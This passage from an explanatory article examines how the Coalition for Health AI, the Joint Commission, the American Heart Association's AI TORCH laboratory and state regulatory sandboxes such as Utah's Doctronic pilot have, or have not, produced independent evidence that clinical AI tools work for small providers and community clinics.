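CHAI has also promoted model cards, which are short summaries of AI products. In a slide presentation, CHAI describes a public national registry in which vendors disclose as much as they can "without compromising IP." A standard card makes products easier to compare, but its information comes from the vendor. CHAI originally planned to produce evidence independently of vendors, but it ended up mostly organizing what they were willing to disclose.

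The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits American hospitals, announced a partnership with CHAI in June 2025. The following year, after consulting more than 100 health care organizations, CHAI released governance playbooks on topics such as AI policy, risk assessment and dealing with vendors. The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI, which very small hospitals can also seek. The certificate covers a hospital's safeguards, monitoring and staff training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It doesn't validate any AI product, so a hospital could earn it while using a sepsis model that works badly on its patients, though good monitoring should eventually reveal the problem.

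In July 2026 CHAI started a program called PULSE for ten public health agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic donated licenses for up to 2,000 people, according to CHAI (2026). The agencies will try generative AI for five uses, such as translating public messages, and CHAI plans to publish what they learn as playbooks in 2027. This could be useful to a county health department that has never tried AI. But the agencies are trying products donated by the companies that make them, and an OpenAI executive said he hoped the pilots would guide broader adoption. A neutral comparison would need to include other products and report any cases where an agency was better off without AI.

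### Smaller laboratories and state test programs

The American Heart Association, a medical charity, has built something closer to CHAI's original idea. It announced a laboratory in 2025 with the data company Dandelion Health, only for AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. The American Heart Association now calls it AI TORCH. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* describes how it works:

1. The developer pays for the review.
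2. Dandelion runs the model on patients' records with the identifying details removed.
3. A panel of experts adds clinical recommendations.
4. A second report estimates what the product would cost or save a health system.

Dandelion can also assemble records from patients who resemble those of a particular hospital, which helps hospitals with too few cases for their own test. If a hospital has many elderly patients with diabetes, for instance, Dandelion can select similar people from its database. The result should be more relevant to the hospital than a national average, but it isn't local validation.

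The laboratory has already produced a report on EchoGo Heart Failure, software from Ultromics. The analysis estimated that the software could have identified one form of heart failure an average of 263 days earlier than usual care. It also projected 477 lives saved per 10,000 patients over five years, according to Ultromics. These estimates come from a model applied to past records, so the benefits depend on doctors acting on the results and treatment working as the model assumes. The announcement gives no figure for false alarms, which a small hospital would need to plan follow-up tests.

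Ultromics also disclosed that the American Heart Association's venture fund had invested in it. The association says the laboratory operates independently of the fund and uses a standard method. That may keep the analysis unbiased, but the association still gains financially if a favorable report helps Ultromics sell its software.

State governments are trying another approach, the sandbox. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* describes it as a program that lets developers test or deploy AI for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes for uses the law would otherwise prohibit. Utah is running a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI helps renew prescriptions. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner still authorizes every request. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot pending further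 discussion, arguing that renewals require a clinician to reassess the patient.

A regulator can require a company to report its mistakes, a power CHAI never had. The pilot still has to be large enough to reveal them. If the AI would make a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 renewal requests, a pilot of 500 would probably include none. The state also has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Anderson asked whether 95 percent accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80, or 70, and admitted that nobody knows.

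The laboratories Anderson gave up were supposed to provide proof that the industry's AI tools work. He considers the lack of such proof the industry's biggest obstacle, according to *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2 December 2026). He now supports sandboxes, including a federal bill to create them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes*.

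### What small providers received

Small providers have gained advice and training plans from CHAI, but very little independent evidence about products.

| What CHAI promised | What followed |
|---|---|
| About 30 laboratories in 2024 | Two companies offering voluntary tests by October 2025 |
| Public report cards on tested models | Vendors could decide whether to publish their results |
| Tools for fitting AI to local patients and monitoring it | Governance playbooks and a list of partner companies |
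| Lower prices for community clinics | CHAI discussed discounts with member companies |

Shared evaluation would most benefit the poorest clinics. Community health centers treat patients whether or not they can pay, and they often lose 2 or 3 percent a year. In August 2025, CHAI and the centers' national association promised a survey, a training course, playbooks and a certification program for vendors, Fierce Healthcare reported. Healthcare Dive noted that more than 60 percent of these centers had trouble with even the cost of maintaining a telehealth platform, so a playbook that depends on hiring an AI specialist won't help them much.

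The partnership also included a plan for shared hubs, which might help these clinics more than the national laboratories would have. Many community clinics already share one installation of a health record system. A hub that runs such a system could test an AI tool once in the software all of them use, then look for clinics whose patients get worse results. The clinics would still have to watch how their own staff used the tool, but they could share much of the work that separate hospitals have to repeat. Anderson said in 2025 that CHAI was helping several large clinic networks start using AI within six months. There is little public evidence so far that the hubs have tested any products.
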